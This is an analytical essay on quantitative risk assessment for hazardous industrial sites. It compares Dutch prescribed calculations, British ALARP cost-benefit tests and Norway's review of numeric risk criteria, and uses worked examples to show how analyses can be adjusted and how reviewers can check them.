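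There is less evidence for complete plants. RIVM's benchmark predates the compulsory software, and RIVM's 2026 timeline of the method lists no similar exercise since. Results have probably become more uniform, since everyone now uses the same software and the same main frequencies. But nobody can tell from the 2002 figures how much results still vary when several consultants decide how to represent a complicated site. RIVM could find out by having them analyse another imaginary plant.

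The shared method makes checking easier. About 200 licence holders use Safeti-NL, mostly consultancies and regional environment agencies, according to the government's *Beleidskompasformulier voor internetconsultatie*. An agency can therefore rerun a company's calculation in the same program. RIVM's *Checklist modellering SAFETI-NL* (2016) takes reviewers through inputs such as equipment location, bunds and release rates, and has a chapter on common errors. Such a checklist would be far less useful if consultants used different models.

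The closest documented case of an understated open input concerns routine air pollution rather than accident risk. VROM-Inspectie's *Toezicht op verlening milieuvergunningen aan grote bedrijven 2010* (2011) describes a chemical company whose calculation used an implausibly low emission figure for a substance that companies must minimise. The calculation counted point sources, such as chimneys, but left out diffuse emissions that were many times larger. Actual concentrations around the site were up to about ten times higher than calculated. The inspectorate does not say whether the omission was deliberate, but the case shows that an incomplete emissions inventory can greatly change the result with the same dispersion model.

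A company can also try several sets of inputs before it shows one to the authority. DNV licenses Safeti-NL only for calculations under the Dutch regulations. Pikaar predicted that this restriction would soon lead to "creative" use, because a company considering an expansion would first want to calculate the consequences privately. Private trials can lead to a safer layout, but the company also learns from them what it would have to declare to pass.

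### When the prescribed value is wrong

A mistake in the manual affects every site that uses it, not just one consultant's clients. Van Xanten and colleagues traced the Dutch failure frequency for pressure vessels to three studies from 1969 to 1975, mainly of steam vessels. A Dutch study of six companies around 1980 had reduced the frequency from those studies by at least a factor of ten without thoroughly justifying the change. The British regulator's figure for the explosion of a stationary tank is 40 to 140 times the Dutch one.

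In *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Infrastructuur en Milieu* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Milieu, 2011), the government conceded that some frequencies were based on limited expert judgement and that their origin was not always fully documented. It denied that this made them wrong, and said RIVM had reservations about the British figures too. It also pointed to studies in which Dutch safety distances were similar to those in neighbouring countries. One such comparison, *An international comparison of four quantitative risk assessment approaches* (Gooijer, Cornil and Lenoble, 2011), used an imaginary LPG plant and found that the British, French, Walloon and Dutch methods gave similar distances even though they were very different.

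Errors in opposite directions may explain part of the agreement. Van Xanten and colleagues calculated the radius within which a fireball from a large road tanker would kill more than half the people. It was 200 metres with the Dutch formula for heat injuries, 130 metres with the British formula and 70 metres with another published formula. A pessimistic estimate of harm can thus partly compensate for an accident frequency that is too low. This is reassuring for LPG, but the errors may not cancel for a toxic gas such as chlorine.

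The government has its own reasons to keep an old value. According to RIVM, the ministry delays prescribing some new findings, for example on the toxicity of substances, because they could affect planning and create situations that require remedial action. RIVM publishes newer versions of the manual and software and advises users to consider the latest findings, but the prescribed versions still determine whether a site meets the limit.

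A consultant who kept an outdated toxicity figure because the new one would put homes inside the contour would be manipulating the analysis. The ministry's choice is similar, but it is public and applies to everyone, which are important differences. Delay is also reasonable to argue for, since people may have bought homes and companies may have invested based on the old calculation. But the honest way to address that concern is to allow existing homes more risk for a time, rather than leave a known error in the calculation.

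The government has also tried to keep results stable. In 2011 it intended to change the software and inputs at most once every five years. Version 9.2 became compulsory in 2025. RIVM's *Consequentieonderzoek Safeti-NL versie 9.2* (2024) reports an agreement with the supplier that contour areas in test studies would change by less than 10% in this version. This limit protects planning decisions from accidental changes in the software, but correcting a serious error ought to move the contours by more than 10%.

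### Safety measures that earn no credit

The standard failure frequencies assume that a company has the usual safety equipment and maintains it. If equipment is missing, the company must install it before anyone may do the calculation. Van Xanten and colleagues object that the calculation therefore hardly distinguishes a well-run site from a poorly run one and does not reward a company for doing more than the standard requires.

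The program also assumes flat, empty land, so it ignores buildings that might shield people from a fire or reflect a pressure wave towards them. RIVM therefore warns against using the method to determine precisely what a measure such as shielding would achieve. At a meeting recorded in RIVM (2025), some practitioners said that standard models such as Safeti-NL could not handle one hazard of new technology, detonations in buildings that house hydrogen electrolysers.

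The method can give credit for a safety measure if the government writes it in. RIVM's *Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid Toelichting* (2025) has a section on heat-resistant coatings and improved unloading hoses for propane deliveries. A draft for chemical pipelines, *Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid Module V* (2025), attaches conditions to its risk reduction factors. Prescribing the credit in this way prevents a consultant from inventing a generous factor for a client, but a company with a new safety device has to wait for the government to add it to the method.

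The government can also credit a safety measure before it is fully in place. In 2005 the LPG industry agreed to fit its tankers with heat-resistant coatings, and the government reduced the distances for existing filling stations before every tanker had one. It argued that clearing sites that would soon meet the limit would waste public money, and it kept larger distances for new developments. The calculation also assumed that tankers had a pressure relief valve, although the law did not require one and the government admitted that a tanker without one could still supply a station.

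The method gives an underground LPG tank a credit that reduces its failure frequency, because a fire cannot heat the tank enough to burst it. The government acknowledged that the tank therefore has a lower failure frequency under the method than an underground tank of non-flammable gas, which is hard to justify.

### Equal treatment and checkability

Schaerlaekens, an official in the Flemish government, defends standard methods by comparing them to speed limits, under which a racing driver gets the same fine as a less capable driver at the same speed. In *Can the theory of risk evaluation and management be applied to land-use* (2025), he argues that a standard approach can provide transparency, comparability and predictability if somebody checks whether it suits the problem. He adds that land-use limits are much stricter than the boundary of unacceptable risk, because planners can often keep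 homes and hazards apart at little cost.

That margin makes some errors tolerable. If the true risk at the Dutch contour were ten times the calculated value, it would be one in 100,000 a year, still a tenth of HSE's upper limit for the public. If it were 100 times the calculated value, it would reach that limit. The British and Dutch explosion frequencies differ by a factor of about 100, so they still need to be examined despite the margin.

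The speed limit comparison is also incomplete because a speed camera measures what the driver is doing, while the Dutch calculation largely assumes that the company is operating its equipment properly. The government responds that risk calculations are only one part of its policy, since permits also require the best available techniques and other rules require safety management. A company must therefore take these measures even when they do not move the contour.

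The strongest argument for the prescribed method may be that local authorities can't be expected to detect much manipulation without it. VROM-Inspectie's *Externe Veiligheid* (2008) found that municipalities had difficulty applying the safety policy and did not always recognise risks. An official who cannot judge a consultant's explosion model can still compare the number of tanks in the calculation with the number on the site.

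## Cost-benefit arguments used to reject safety measures

A British operator that meets every numeric limit must still reduce its risks to as low as reasonably practicable, and no single figure fixed in advance decides whether it has done enough. If analysts adjusted their assumptions only because of fixed limits, they would not do so when arguing about individual safety measures.

### Who has to prove what

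For onshore chemical sites, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, reduces the test to two questions: what more could the operator do to reduce the risk, and why has it not done it? The operator must adopt any measure that looks reasonable on engineering grounds unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. OGUK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), for the British offshore industry, likewise makes companies responsible for setting out and justifying how they manage their risks.

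The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor, because whoever bears it will often lose. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, another withdrawn HSE instruction to inspectors, says the uncertainty in an accident's frequency can be a factor of ten or more. HSE wanted the operator to bear the burden of proof, and expected measures that looked reasonable to go ahead when the uncertainty was large.

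Analysts compare costs with lives using the value of preventing a fatality, which puts a price on small reductions in risk rather than on a particular person's life. If 1,000 people would each pay £2,000 to remove a one-in-1,000 chance of dying, they would together pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. The analyst multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor to find the most the company must spend. HSE told inspectors to expect a factor of at least 1, and possibly 2, for risks that are nearly broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the boundary with unacceptable risk. Between these two levels, inspectors had to use their judgement.

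### A £2 million measure

Suppose a water-spray system for an offshore platform costs £2 million. Without it, fires are expected to kill 0.02 people a year, and the analyst thinks it would prevent a quarter of those deaths. It would save 0.005 lives a year, or 0.1 lives over the platform's remaining 20 years. At £2 million a life, the benefit is £200,000. A disproportion factor of 6 requires the company to spend up to six times that benefit, or £1.2 million, so it is allowed to reject the system.

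If the system would prevent half the deaths, the ceiling rises to £2.4 million and the company must install it. The choice between a quarter and a half depends on factors such as how quickly the spray starts and whether the pipework survives an explosion, and honest engineers could disagree about either.

The value of a life matters too. HSE's instructions to inspectors used about £1 million, and its guidance for onshore sites gave £1.65 million as a 2008 figure:

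| Value of preventing a death | Ceiling if the system prevents a quarter of deaths | Ceiling if it prevents half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £1 million | £0.6 million | £1.2 million |
| £1.65 million | £0.99 million | £1.98 million |
| £2 million | £1.2 million | £2.4 million |

Even the higher estimate, £1.65 million, leaves the ceiling £20,000 below the cost. A company that compared a 2008 value with today's equipment prices would therefore bias the result against safety without changing any engineering assumption.

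An analyst who accepts the higher estimate and the £2 million value can still get the system rejected. Any one of these changes is enough:

| Change | Calculation | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.01 × 20 × £2 million × 6 | £2.4 million |
| The platform closes after 15 years | 0.01 × 15 × £2 million × 6 | £1.8 million |
| The analyst discounts future benefits at 3.5% a year | 0.01 × 14.2 × £2 million × 6 | £1.7 million |
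| The factor is 4.5 | 0.01 × 20 × £2 million × 4.5 | £1.8 million |

The assumed closing date is unreliable because companies often keep platforms running longer than they first planned. An operator could reject the spray system by assuming a 15-year life, then apply for an extension in year 14.

### Costs, savings and packages

Companies can also adjust the cost estimates. HSE required realistic costs for equipment that was fit for purpose. Under that rule, a company could not price an unnecessarily elaborate version and then reject it as too expensive. HSE also told inspectors to deduct the company's own savings, such as lower replacement costs for damaged plant, from the cost before comparing it with the benefits.

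HSE's guidance for onshore sites treats such savings differently, listing avoided asset losses and avoided increases in insurance premiums among the possible benefits. Suppose the spray system, at the lower estimate of its effect, also saves the company £400,000 in expected fire damage. If the analyst deducts that from the cost, £1.6 million remains, which is above the £1.2 million ceiling, and the company may refuse to install the system. If the analyst counts it as a benefit, the total benefit is £600,000. Six times that is £3.6 million, which is more than the £2 million cost, so the company must install the system. An analyst could find support for either method in HSE's documents.

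A company can also reject a package that contains a worthwhile part. The £2 million might consist of £300,000 for nozzles around the equipment most likely to burn and £1.7 million for the rest of the module, with each part preventing half of the 0.1 deaths. The ceiling for each part is £600,000, so the company would have to buy the first part if it were assessed separately, but it can reject the two together. HSE guards against this by requiring companies to adopt every reasonably practicable option or combination of options, and to compare them all with the same starting point, but an inspector can apply that rule only to options that somebody has listed.

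Differences between companies can be unintentional. In 2025 ORR, Britain's rail regulator, reviewed how rail businesses test what is reasonably practicable. A year later it wrote that the review had found they could weigh the costs and benefits of safety measures more consistently. The industry's Rail Safety and Standards Board updated its cost-benefit guidance and calculation tool in July 2025. A common tool can set the value of a life and the discount rate, but someone still has to estimate how many deaths a measure would prevent.

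### The fixed limits inside ALARP

British ALARP still depends partly on fixed numbers, because the disproportion factor varies with where the calculated risk lies between the upper and lower boundaries. An analyst who lowers the calculated risk therefore also lowers the factor.

HSE never settled how the factor should change between the boundaries. Suppose it falls evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 at an individual risk of one in 1,000 a year to 2 at one in 1,000,000. A factor of 6 then corresponds to a risk of about 3.2 in 100,000. If the analyst halves the estimated frequency of fires, and fires account for all of the risk, the factor drops to 5.2. The number of lives the spray system would save also halves, to 0.05. The most the company must spend falls by more than half, from £1.2 million to £0.52 million, because the lower frequency reduces both the factor and the number of lives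 saved.

At the lower boundary the factor drops to zero. HSE assumed that further measures were not reasonably practicable once the risk was broadly acceptable and the site followed good practice, although operators should still consider obvious and cheap ones. An operator whose site has a calculated risk of 1.1 in a million therefore has something to gain from lowering the result to 0.9 in a million. This incentive matters more for the risk to people living near a chemical plant than for the risk to offshore workers. Someone who spends 2,920 hours a year on a platform with a FAR of 1 has an individual risk of 2.9 in 100,000, nearly thirty times the boundary.

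A low estimate of the fire frequency helps a company both to meet a limit and to reject a measure. But the company gains from overstating how well its existing protective equipment works when it has to meet a limit, and from understating what new equipment would add when it wants to reject it. If its QRA for one platform assumes that a spray system prevents half of all fire deaths, and its cost-benefit analysis for a similar platform assumes a quarter, a reviewer can ask the company to explain the difference.

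### Removing what is already there

Reverse ALARP, the use of cost-benefit analysis to argue against accepted safety measures, can also be applied to existing equipment. Suppose the spray system is already on the platform and will cost £2 million to maintain over the next 20 years. The operator calculates that the system saves 0.1 lives, applies the factor of 6 and concludes that it need not spend more than £1.2 million, so it proposes to switch the system off.

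The arithmetic is the same as before, so there is a case for treating the two platforms alike. If one operator may decline to spend £2 million to save 0.1 lives, it seems arbitrary to require another to keep spending it. A strict rule against removal could also make companies reluctant to try a new measure, since they might never be able to remove it.

HSE nevertheless expected relaxation to be exceptional. Its examples are new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people had thought, and a significant fall in the number of people at risk. It would not accept a less protected option because it was significantly cheaper. HSE treated existing good practice as the minimum, whatever a calculation for a particular site might show. It did allow cost to justify differences between sites, accepting that it might not be reasonably practicable to fit an old plant with something that every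 new plant must have.

The uncertainty in the calculation is a good reason for that reluctance. If the true frequency of fires could be ten times higher or lower than the estimate, the system saves between 0.01 and 1 life, and the ceiling is between £120,000 and £12 million. A range that wide cannot show that £2 million is grossly disproportionate. The calculation would be equally weak evidence for buying the system, but ALARP puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to do without it.

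HSE still uses the decision-making framework that its two withdrawn documents drew on, *Reducing risks, protecting people*, and describes it as the approach its inspectors take to evaluating risks.

### Norwegian companies in 2005 and 2006

*ALARP-prosesser* (Vinnem, Haugen and colleagues, 2006), a study for the Norwegian petroleum regulator, examined how nine operators carried out their duty to reduce risk beyond the numeric criteria. The regulator asked the companies for their internal documents, and each company explained its practice at a meeting between August and October 2005.

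Many companies responded to the request with their rules on risk acceptance criteria. Their instructions on ALARP ranged from four or five lines to more than ten pages. The shortest called only for measures to reduce risk when it exceeded the acceptance criteria. Ordinary platforms met the FAR limit of 10 by a wide margin, so with that limit this rule would hardly ever have required any measures.

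Some companies had also reversed the burden of proof, requiring evidence that a measure brought enough benefit before they would adopt it. If nobody can say whether the spray system would prevent a quarter or half of the deaths, a company that follows the rule has to install it, while one that reverses the rule can refuse. Neither has to alter an estimate. Vinnem and colleagues describe the reversal as a widespread misunderstanding, which is plausible, but it also saved the companies money.

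In his 2021 report, Vinnem says the same investigation found that some companies practised reverse ALARP, which he calls "negative ALARP". He doesn't say how many companies did this or which measures they left out. Vinnem helped write the 2006 report, so his recollection is well informed, but it is not independent confirmation.

Vinnem and colleagues disclosed that Vinnem and Terje Aven, who checked the report's quality, had worked for almost all of the companies. They also described the companies' practices without naming the companies. Consultants with such ties had more reason to criticize gently than to invent a failing. Vinnem and colleagues also credited a few companies with involving both managers and employees in broad discussions of risk and using cost-benefit calculations only in exceptional cases.

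Norwegian rules already barred some possible uses of reverse ALARP. A company could not use a risk calculation to set aside a specific legal requirement, and had to meet the minimum level of safety regardless of cost. Accepted practice that went beyond the legal minimum had less protection. The regulations allowed a company to refuse a measure if its cost was in "vesentlig misforhold" (significant disproportion) to the reduction in risk. Vinnem and colleagues thought readers might take this as a weaker test than the British one.

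Most of the companies, including some with otherwise good procedures, also had trouble documenting why they had rejected a measure. Vinnem considers it a strength of the British regime that operators must record rejected measures as well as accepted ones. Without such a record, an inspector may not know that anyone considered the spray system, let alone be able to ask where its assumed effect came from.

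### Assessments written after the decision

*Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment*, which the Health and Safety Laboratory produced for HSE, includes among its pitfalls assessments written to justify a decision already made and assessments that divide exposure to a hazard among several people. The laboratory searched the literature for published criticisms of risk assessment and presented examples of good practice alongside pitfalls that HSE had encountered.

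A company can write a cost-benefit analysis to justify a decision it has already made, even when no numeric risk limit applies. A manager who has decided against a spray system wants a document that supports the decision, and an analyst can provide one by estimating that the system would have little effect, that it would cost a lot, or that the facility has a short remaining life. An investigator can check whether the decision came before the analysis. If the company cancelled the purchase in March and commissioned the analysis in May, the analysis cannot have been the reason for the cancellation.

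A limit on individual risk does, however, give a company a direct reason to divide exposure among workers. Suppose one person doing a dangerous job all year would have a 3 in 1,000 chance of being killed, three times HSE's upper limit for workers. If six people share the job equally, each has a risk of 0.5 in 1,000 from it, and the job appears to meet the limit. The expected number of deaths is still 0.003 a year, and it could rise if each of the six gets less practice.

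Sharing the work reduces the risk to the person who used to do all of it, so the figure of 0.5 in 1,000 is correct. But it is misleading if the six workers spend the rest of their time on other dangerous jobs that the assessment leaves out, much as an analysis of one unattended platform leaves out a crew's visits to the others. A cost-benefit calculation is harder to distort in this way. A guard that would prevent half the deaths saves 0.0015 lives a year whether one person or six people do the job, although the lower individual risk might persuade an inspector to accept a smaller disproportion factor. HSE's instructions on ALARP therefore required inspectors to consider the total risk to everyone as well as the risk to the most exposed person.

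These cases are better evidence of motive than the disputes over ignition probabilities, because an assessment written to support an earlier decision is not meant to find out the risk. But the Laboratory chose its 26 case studies to teach people what to avoid, so they are no basis for judging how common the practice was or whether it was more common where a numeric limit applied.

### What remains of the causal claim

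Critics who say that fixed limits create the wish to manipulate an analysis have to explain why companies also manipulate cost-benefit arguments. The Norwegian companies that practised reverse ALARP did have numeric limits, so they do not show how companies behave without any. But their limits on risk to people were so loose that they had nothing to gain from a lower risk estimate for an ordinary platform. They still had a reason to want a particular answer when a measure cost £2 million, because they wanted to avoid the expense. The figures worth adjusting were the effect of the measure, its cost and the disproportion factor.

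The claim still holds in a narrower form. A fixed limit can add a reason to adjust an analysis, as it does when a company divides one dangerous job among six people. It can also make an unfavourable result more serious. An operator may have to rebuild part of the platform if its refuge fails the TRIF limit, but only has to buy a spray system if it can't justify leaving one out. However, a strict limit gives only the companies close to it a reason to adjust their analyses. Under ALARP, every possible measure has its own cut-off, so even a platform well below all the limits can need dozens of calculations in which somebody would prefer a particular result.

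Those calculations are also harder to test for manipulation. An investigator can look for TRIFs bunched just below one in 1,000, but the cut-off for a safety measure depends on the disproportion factor, which the company may have chosen itself. The best available check is probably to list all the measures a company has considered and calculate the cost per life saved for each. The spray system costs £20 million per life on the lower estimate and £10 million on the higher one. If the company rejected it at £20 million but had paid £25 million per life for a measure it wanted for other reasons, an inspector would have good reason to ask how it arrived at its estimate of a quarter.

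## Whether to abolish the criteria: Norway's review since 2020

Abolishing a numeric limit removes the reason to push a result below it, but also leaves outsiders without a number to compare the result with. Norway's petroleum regulator, now called Havtil, began to examine that choice in 2020 by commissioning an evaluation from the consultancy Proactima. A critic responded to the evaluation in 2021, and Proactima compared the options in more detail in 2023.

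### Earlier proposals

Terje Aven, a professor of risk and safety at the University of Stavanger, and Jan Erik Vinnem had argued in the mid-2000s that Norway could drop the limits and rely on the ALARP principle instead. According to Vinnem's later summary, they expected this to reduce risk more for the same cost.

A fixed limit could direct money to where it reduces risk less. In an invented example, a company has 50 million kroner to spend on two platforms. Platform A loses a main safety function 1.1 times in 10,000 years and platform B 0.9 times. The money would lower A's figure by 0.2 or B's by 0.5. A limit of one loss in 10,000 years for each platform forces the company to spend the money on A, which lowers the combined figure from 2.0 to 1.8. Without the limit, the company could spend it on B and lower the combined figure to 1.5.

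The crew of platform A would have good reason to object, since they would still be on the more dangerous platform. The company also has to spend the money on B instead of keeping it. ALARP requires this unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk reduction, so the proposal depends on how well companies fulfil that duty.

In 2013, by contrast, an expert group that reviewed the safety rules for the Ministry of Labour recommended that the authorities put considerably more weight on how the industry used acceptance criteria, risk analyses and risk reduction. The group thought major accidents might be the weak point of a system that relied on trust, and noted that few of the people it heard from had mentioned such accidents. Neither the regulations nor the regulator's practice provided for explicit approval of risk analyses. The group suggested reconsidering this, and warned that the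 regulator might need more staff and expertise.

Vinnem was a member of the group, known in Norway as the first Engen committee after Ole Andreas Engen, who later helped write Proactima's evaluation. According to Vinnem, the regulator took no concrete step towards changing the rules on criteria until it commissioned that evaluation.

### What the regulator asked for

Much of the criticism in the 2020 evaluation came from the regulator. It wrote in its invitation to tender that many analyses served to compare results with criteria even though the results were clearly well within them, and that companies used risk analysis largely for "trivial" verification. Abrahamsen and colleagues, who carried out the evaluation, repeated the passage in their summary. The regulator also wanted alternatives in which criteria would control decisions less, and asked whether it should give them less weight,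 adjust them or remove them. It did not explicitly mention making them stricter, though "adjust" could include that.

The team included consultants from Proactima and academics from Stavanger, among them Aven. Some members had played central roles in RISP, the industry project that developed standard methods for familiar designs, and this experience makes the team's descriptions of design projects valuable. The regulator said it wanted an independent report, but it met the team regularly and commented on draft chapters. Their shared view that analysis has become trivial verification is therefore closer to one observation than to two independent ones.

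### "Unfortunate adaptations"

Very little of the case against the criteria concerns manipulation. Abrahamsen and colleagues list seven problems with using numeric criteria to guarantee a minimum level of safety, and the last is that such criteria often lead to "uheldige tilpasninger" (unfortunate adaptations). They explain that analysts concentrate on meeting the criteria and neglect other matters. They support this with experience from fields such as quality management and cite no altered analysis of a platform.

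The comparison with quality management is reasonable. A factory that rewards its managers for fewer recorded defects may get better products or less accurate records. But the comparison shows only that people sometimes game performance measures. It does not show how often Norwegian analysts have done so, or whether they changed the inputs to an analysis or just spent too little time on questions the criterion did not cover.

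Those two kinds of adaptation call for different evidence. A company whose result is a tenth of the limit can still neglect other questions, because passing gives it an excuse to stop thinking. The complaint about trivial verification therefore supports the charge of neglect, but not that of altering inputs.

At the regulator's seminar in November 2021, the Equinor adviser who recalled people "playing with numbers" came closer to describing manipulation but gave no example either.

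### Mechanical decisions and weak knowledge

Abrahamsen and colleagues write more about what happens after the analysis is finished, when they want managers to review the result, consider what the analysis left out and then decide. A numeric criterion makes it easy to skip this review, because the result already seems to settle whether the risk is acceptable. In their riser example, the managers never ask why seven pipes need fire protection when six do not.

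Removing the numeric criteria would not guarantee a better review, because a manager who is content when an analysis meets them may be just as content with a consultant's assurance that the risk is "low". But the manager would at least have to read an argument instead of just comparing two figures.

A single calculated frequency also doesn't show how uncertain the analyst is. Suppose two designs each have a calculated frequency of 0.4 in 10,000 for losing a safety function. The first uses familiar equipment, and the analyst believes the figure is right to within a factor of two, so the true value should be between 0.2 and 0.8 in 10,000. The second is new, and its figure could be wrong by a factor of ten, so the range is 0.04 to 4 in 10,000. Both designs pass a limit of one in 10,000, although the true frequency for the second could be four times that limit.

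Abrahamsen and colleagues conclude that numeric limits are useful only when engineers know a moderate amount about a technology. Engineers who know it very well can follow established solutions without the calculation. When they know little, the calculation is not informative enough, and they should concentrate on learning more and on designs that can withstand surprises.

Vinnem finds this too simple. New designs often combine familiar components in new ways, so data may exist for the parts even if nobody has operated the whole. Companies also test new technology extensively before they use it. If much uncertainty remains, the analyst can make cautious assumptions or the company can require a larger margin to the limit. An analysis can also help a company choose between two layouts, because an error in a leak frequency used for both does not change which one comes out safer.

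The last point is correct but does not justify a limit, since the safer of two layouts may still be too dangerous. The suggestion about margins is more useful. If the result multiplied by the uncertainty factor had to stay below one in 10,000, the familiar design would pass at 0.8 and the new one would fail at 4. But the company would then have a reason to overstate its knowledge. An analyst could get the new design through by claiming that its figure was right to within a factor of two, and a reviewer would find that claim harder to check than an ignition probability. The same problem affects an alternative that Abrahamsen and colleagues discuss, which combines a numeric limit with a rating of how strong the knowledge behind the result is.

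### A criterion without a number

Abrahamsen and colleagues suggest a qualitative criterion as a possible replacement. The company would have to argue that the risk to people, the environment and property was no higher than the level established in the industry today. It would base this argument on an overall assessment of possible events, their consequences, the barriers against them, probability, knowledge, uncertainty and robustness.

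This covers far more than a probability does, but it leaves open what "the level established in the industry" means. Suppose that five existing platforms lose a safety function 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 times in 10,000 years, and a new design would lose it 0.6 times. The new design is worse than the average of 0.5 but better than two of the five. A company could defend the design by comparing it with those two and giving sound engineering reasons for choosing them. The regulator could prevent this by naming the platforms for comparison in advance, but that would be much like setting a fixed limit.

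The company might also offset a weakness in one part of the assessment with a strength in another, such as a higher chance of explosion with better escape routes. Engineers should be able to make such trade-offs, and a good reviewer might well accept this one. But the reviewer would have to judge, without a common unit, whether the company had weighed the two fairly.

Abrahamsen and colleagues accept that a qualitative assessment can be less orderly and harder to trace than a numeric one. But they warn strongly against wanting a formula for every risk decision, because many of the relevant judgements are hard to measure.

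Their own account of ALARP raises a more serious doubt. They write that the duty to reduce risk works badly in practice because it depends on somebody wanting to find improvements. They observe that the industry's interests and values differ from society's, and question whether it can be expected to develop such processes actively. That is a good reason not to rely on ALARP alone, but it also applies to a system without numeric limits, which would depend even more on companies looking for improvements willingly.

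### Proven designs instead of calculations

RISP is meant to avoid the choice between a late calculation and an open-ended judgement. It grew out of a project by the industry association Norsk olje og gass, which in 2015 recommended abandoning the traditional detailed probability calculations and the comparison with fixed criteria such as a FAR limit or one in 10,000. Between 2018 and 2020, operators and engineering contractors turned the recommendations into methods for the design phases of a project. They worked on the premise that existing regulations, including the limit for main safety functions, should not restrict their proposals.

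According to Abrahamsen and colleagues, the project defined a "validity envelope" for each type of accident, such as a fire or an explosion. The envelope is the set of conditions under which a familiar solution is good enough. For some types, the project also developed a simplified model. If an area of the platform fits the envelope, the engineers can use the model or the familiar solution without a full QRA. Before doing so, they use an extended hazard study, known as HAZAN, to look for unusual features.

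Suppose an explosion model is valid for modules of up to 5,000 cubic metres with two open sides. A company whose module measures 5,200 cubic metres has a reason to describe it as smaller, or to call a partly covered side open. An inspector can check the volume on a drawing, much as a Dutch official can count the tanks on a site. Features that nobody thought to include in the envelope are harder to check, and the inspector depends on the HAZAN to find them.

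The fixed limit also remains part of the method, because analysts have already compared the recognised solution with it. Any error in the earlier analyses therefore passes to the new platforms, so the quality of those analyses matters more under RISP than it did before. If analysts once put a standard module at 0.8 in 10,000 when the true figure was 1.6 in 10,000, every later copy will exceed the limit and no project will recalculate the risk.

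Vinnem objects instead that RISP rests on the idea that what has proved good enough is still good enough, although Norwegian law requires continuous improvement. When he asked the project's management about this, they replied that improvement received no less attention in RISP than in traditional analysis, but conceded to some extent that it received too little there. According to RISP's final documentation, its models should provide the same level of safety as today, and Vinnem takes this as confirmation of his view.

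He is right that a method built to reproduce today's level of safety will not raise it by itself. But he compares it with traditional analyses that commonly end by recommending safety measures, and these achieve little if they come after the contractor has ordered the steel. Deciding early to make a platform as safe as the last one may do more good than recommending improvements late and having the company reject them as too expensive.

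### Why Vinnem changed his mind

Vinnem answered Proactima in October 2021 on behalf of his consultancy, Preventor. He now advised against what he and Aven had once recommended. He wrote that their reasoning had suited an industry of a few large, robust operators that were very willing to pay extra for safety, but that this industry no longer existed.

In 2005 Norway began refunding exploration costs to attract more companies, and most of the companies operating there in 2021 had arrived since then. Vinnem describes the newcomers as small and medium-sized European energy companies and investment funds. In his account, they were less willing than the older companies to support joint work on standards and safety improvements, and their attitude spread. The fall in the oil price after 2013 made every company focus on costs, and many reduced their specialist staff.

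The regulator warned several times after 2014 that cost-cutting was leading to more serious incidents. The industry denied this for a long time, but Vinnem says that after the large fire at the Melkøya gas plant in 2020, industry representatives had to admit that cuts could do this.

These are one experienced observer's impressions, and he did not measure how attitudes changed. The regulator's figures for deaths per hour worked did not rise in the same period, but this is weak evidence against him because deaths are now so rare that safety could deteriorate for years before the figures rose. An admission that cost-cutting can contribute to incidents also does not establish that new operators manage risk worse than old ones.

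His argument about manipulation depends less on who the operators are. He wants to limit "manipulation that is impossible to expose", and thinks companies would have more room to manipulate their arguments for one design over another if the requirements were only general. He observes that it is easy to disagree with the conclusion of an overall assessment but much harder to show where in the assessment the disagreement lies. Under such a system, the regulator would also have to judge each case separately, which would take a lot of time. Companies could not predict its decisions, and it would struggle to treat them equally.

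A reviewer who thinks an ignition probability is too low can substitute a higher one and check whether the platform still meets the criteria. If the company writes only that ignition is "unlikely" and the escape routes are "robust", the reviewer can dispute both words but cannot show that the platform should fail.

But that advantage comes mostly from the calculation, which a company could still publish without a limit. The limit adds an agreed consequence, since the platform fails if the reviewer's corrected figure exceeds it. If there were no limit, the company could reply that the higher figure is acceptable too. The advantage also depends on somebody checking the analysis, and the 2013 expert group had found that Norwegian practice did not require the regulator to approve QRAs.

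Vinnem's direct evidence is no better than Proactima's. He believes companies presented a few economic decisions as decisions about risk, but those decisions date from when the limits were in force, so they do not show that such cases would become more common without limits.

His doubts about the duties that would remain are a better reason for caution. Without the criteria, Norway would have to rely on requirements for risk reduction and continuous improvement. He thinks the risk reduction requirement has never shaped how companies work. Companies used to accept the requirement for continuous improvement, but over the previous five to ten years a "good enough" attitude had gradually replaced that acceptance. He also fears that reverse ALARP would spread. Britain's version of ALARP has a firmer basis in the courts and stricter rules on documentation, so Britain's experience does not show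 that Norway could manage with ALARP as Norwegian law now states it.

### Four options

Abrahamsen and colleagues described three broad approaches to regulation, and Vinnem added a fourth, in which the authorities would make the limits stricter. Aven and colleagues compared all four approaches for the regulator in 2023. Three of the team's four members had also worked on the 2020 evaluation.

| Option | What happens to the limits | Vinnem's ranking | Strengths and weaknesses according to Aven and colleagues |
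| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop requiring criteria | Companies may still set their own, but the rules demand only good risk management | Advises against it | Flexible and suited to new designs, but depends on competence and good intentions |
| Keep some limits set by the authorities | One in 10,000 for main safety functions could stay, while operators would no longer have to set criteria | Third | Mostly between the options above and below |
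| Keep the present system and improve it | Operators still set their own limits and must justify them | Second | Familiar and fairly transparent, but tends to freeze the level of safety |
| Make the requirements stricter | The authorities decide how strict company limits must be, and these tighten over time | First | Encourages improvement, but is rigid and hard to apply to new designs |

Abrahamsen and colleagues made no firm choice in 2020, saying that a clear recommendation for any of their options would need considerably more study. They called an improved version of the present system the most interesting option in practical terms and the least risky to introduce. Vinnem nevertheless thought they obviously preferred a system without required criteria, since several of them had argued for one for years. Their summary partly supports him, because it presents numeric limits as suitable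 for only one kind of situation. But they also suggested that the authorities consider limits on individual risk, which would give numbers a larger role.

Vinnem would prefer to regulate the limits through the plan for development and operation, the document in which an operator seeks permission to develop a field. The operator would have to state and justify its limits there and explain how it would revise them later. The regulator could refuse to support a plan whose limits were too loose. Vinnem considers this a strong form of control because the authorities formally approve the plan but only consent to the later steps.

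The new requirement would work only if the regulator used it. Vinnem had found in earlier research that the regulator's comments on the plans for two projects were very brief and mentioned none of the uncertainties in the chosen designs, though he allows that it may have raised them with the companies beforehand. The requirement would also have come too late for most of the projects it was meant for. Temporary tax rules gave companies a strong reason to submit their plans before the end of 2022, and Vinnem expected few new projects after about 2030, while he estimated that changing the regulations would take several years.

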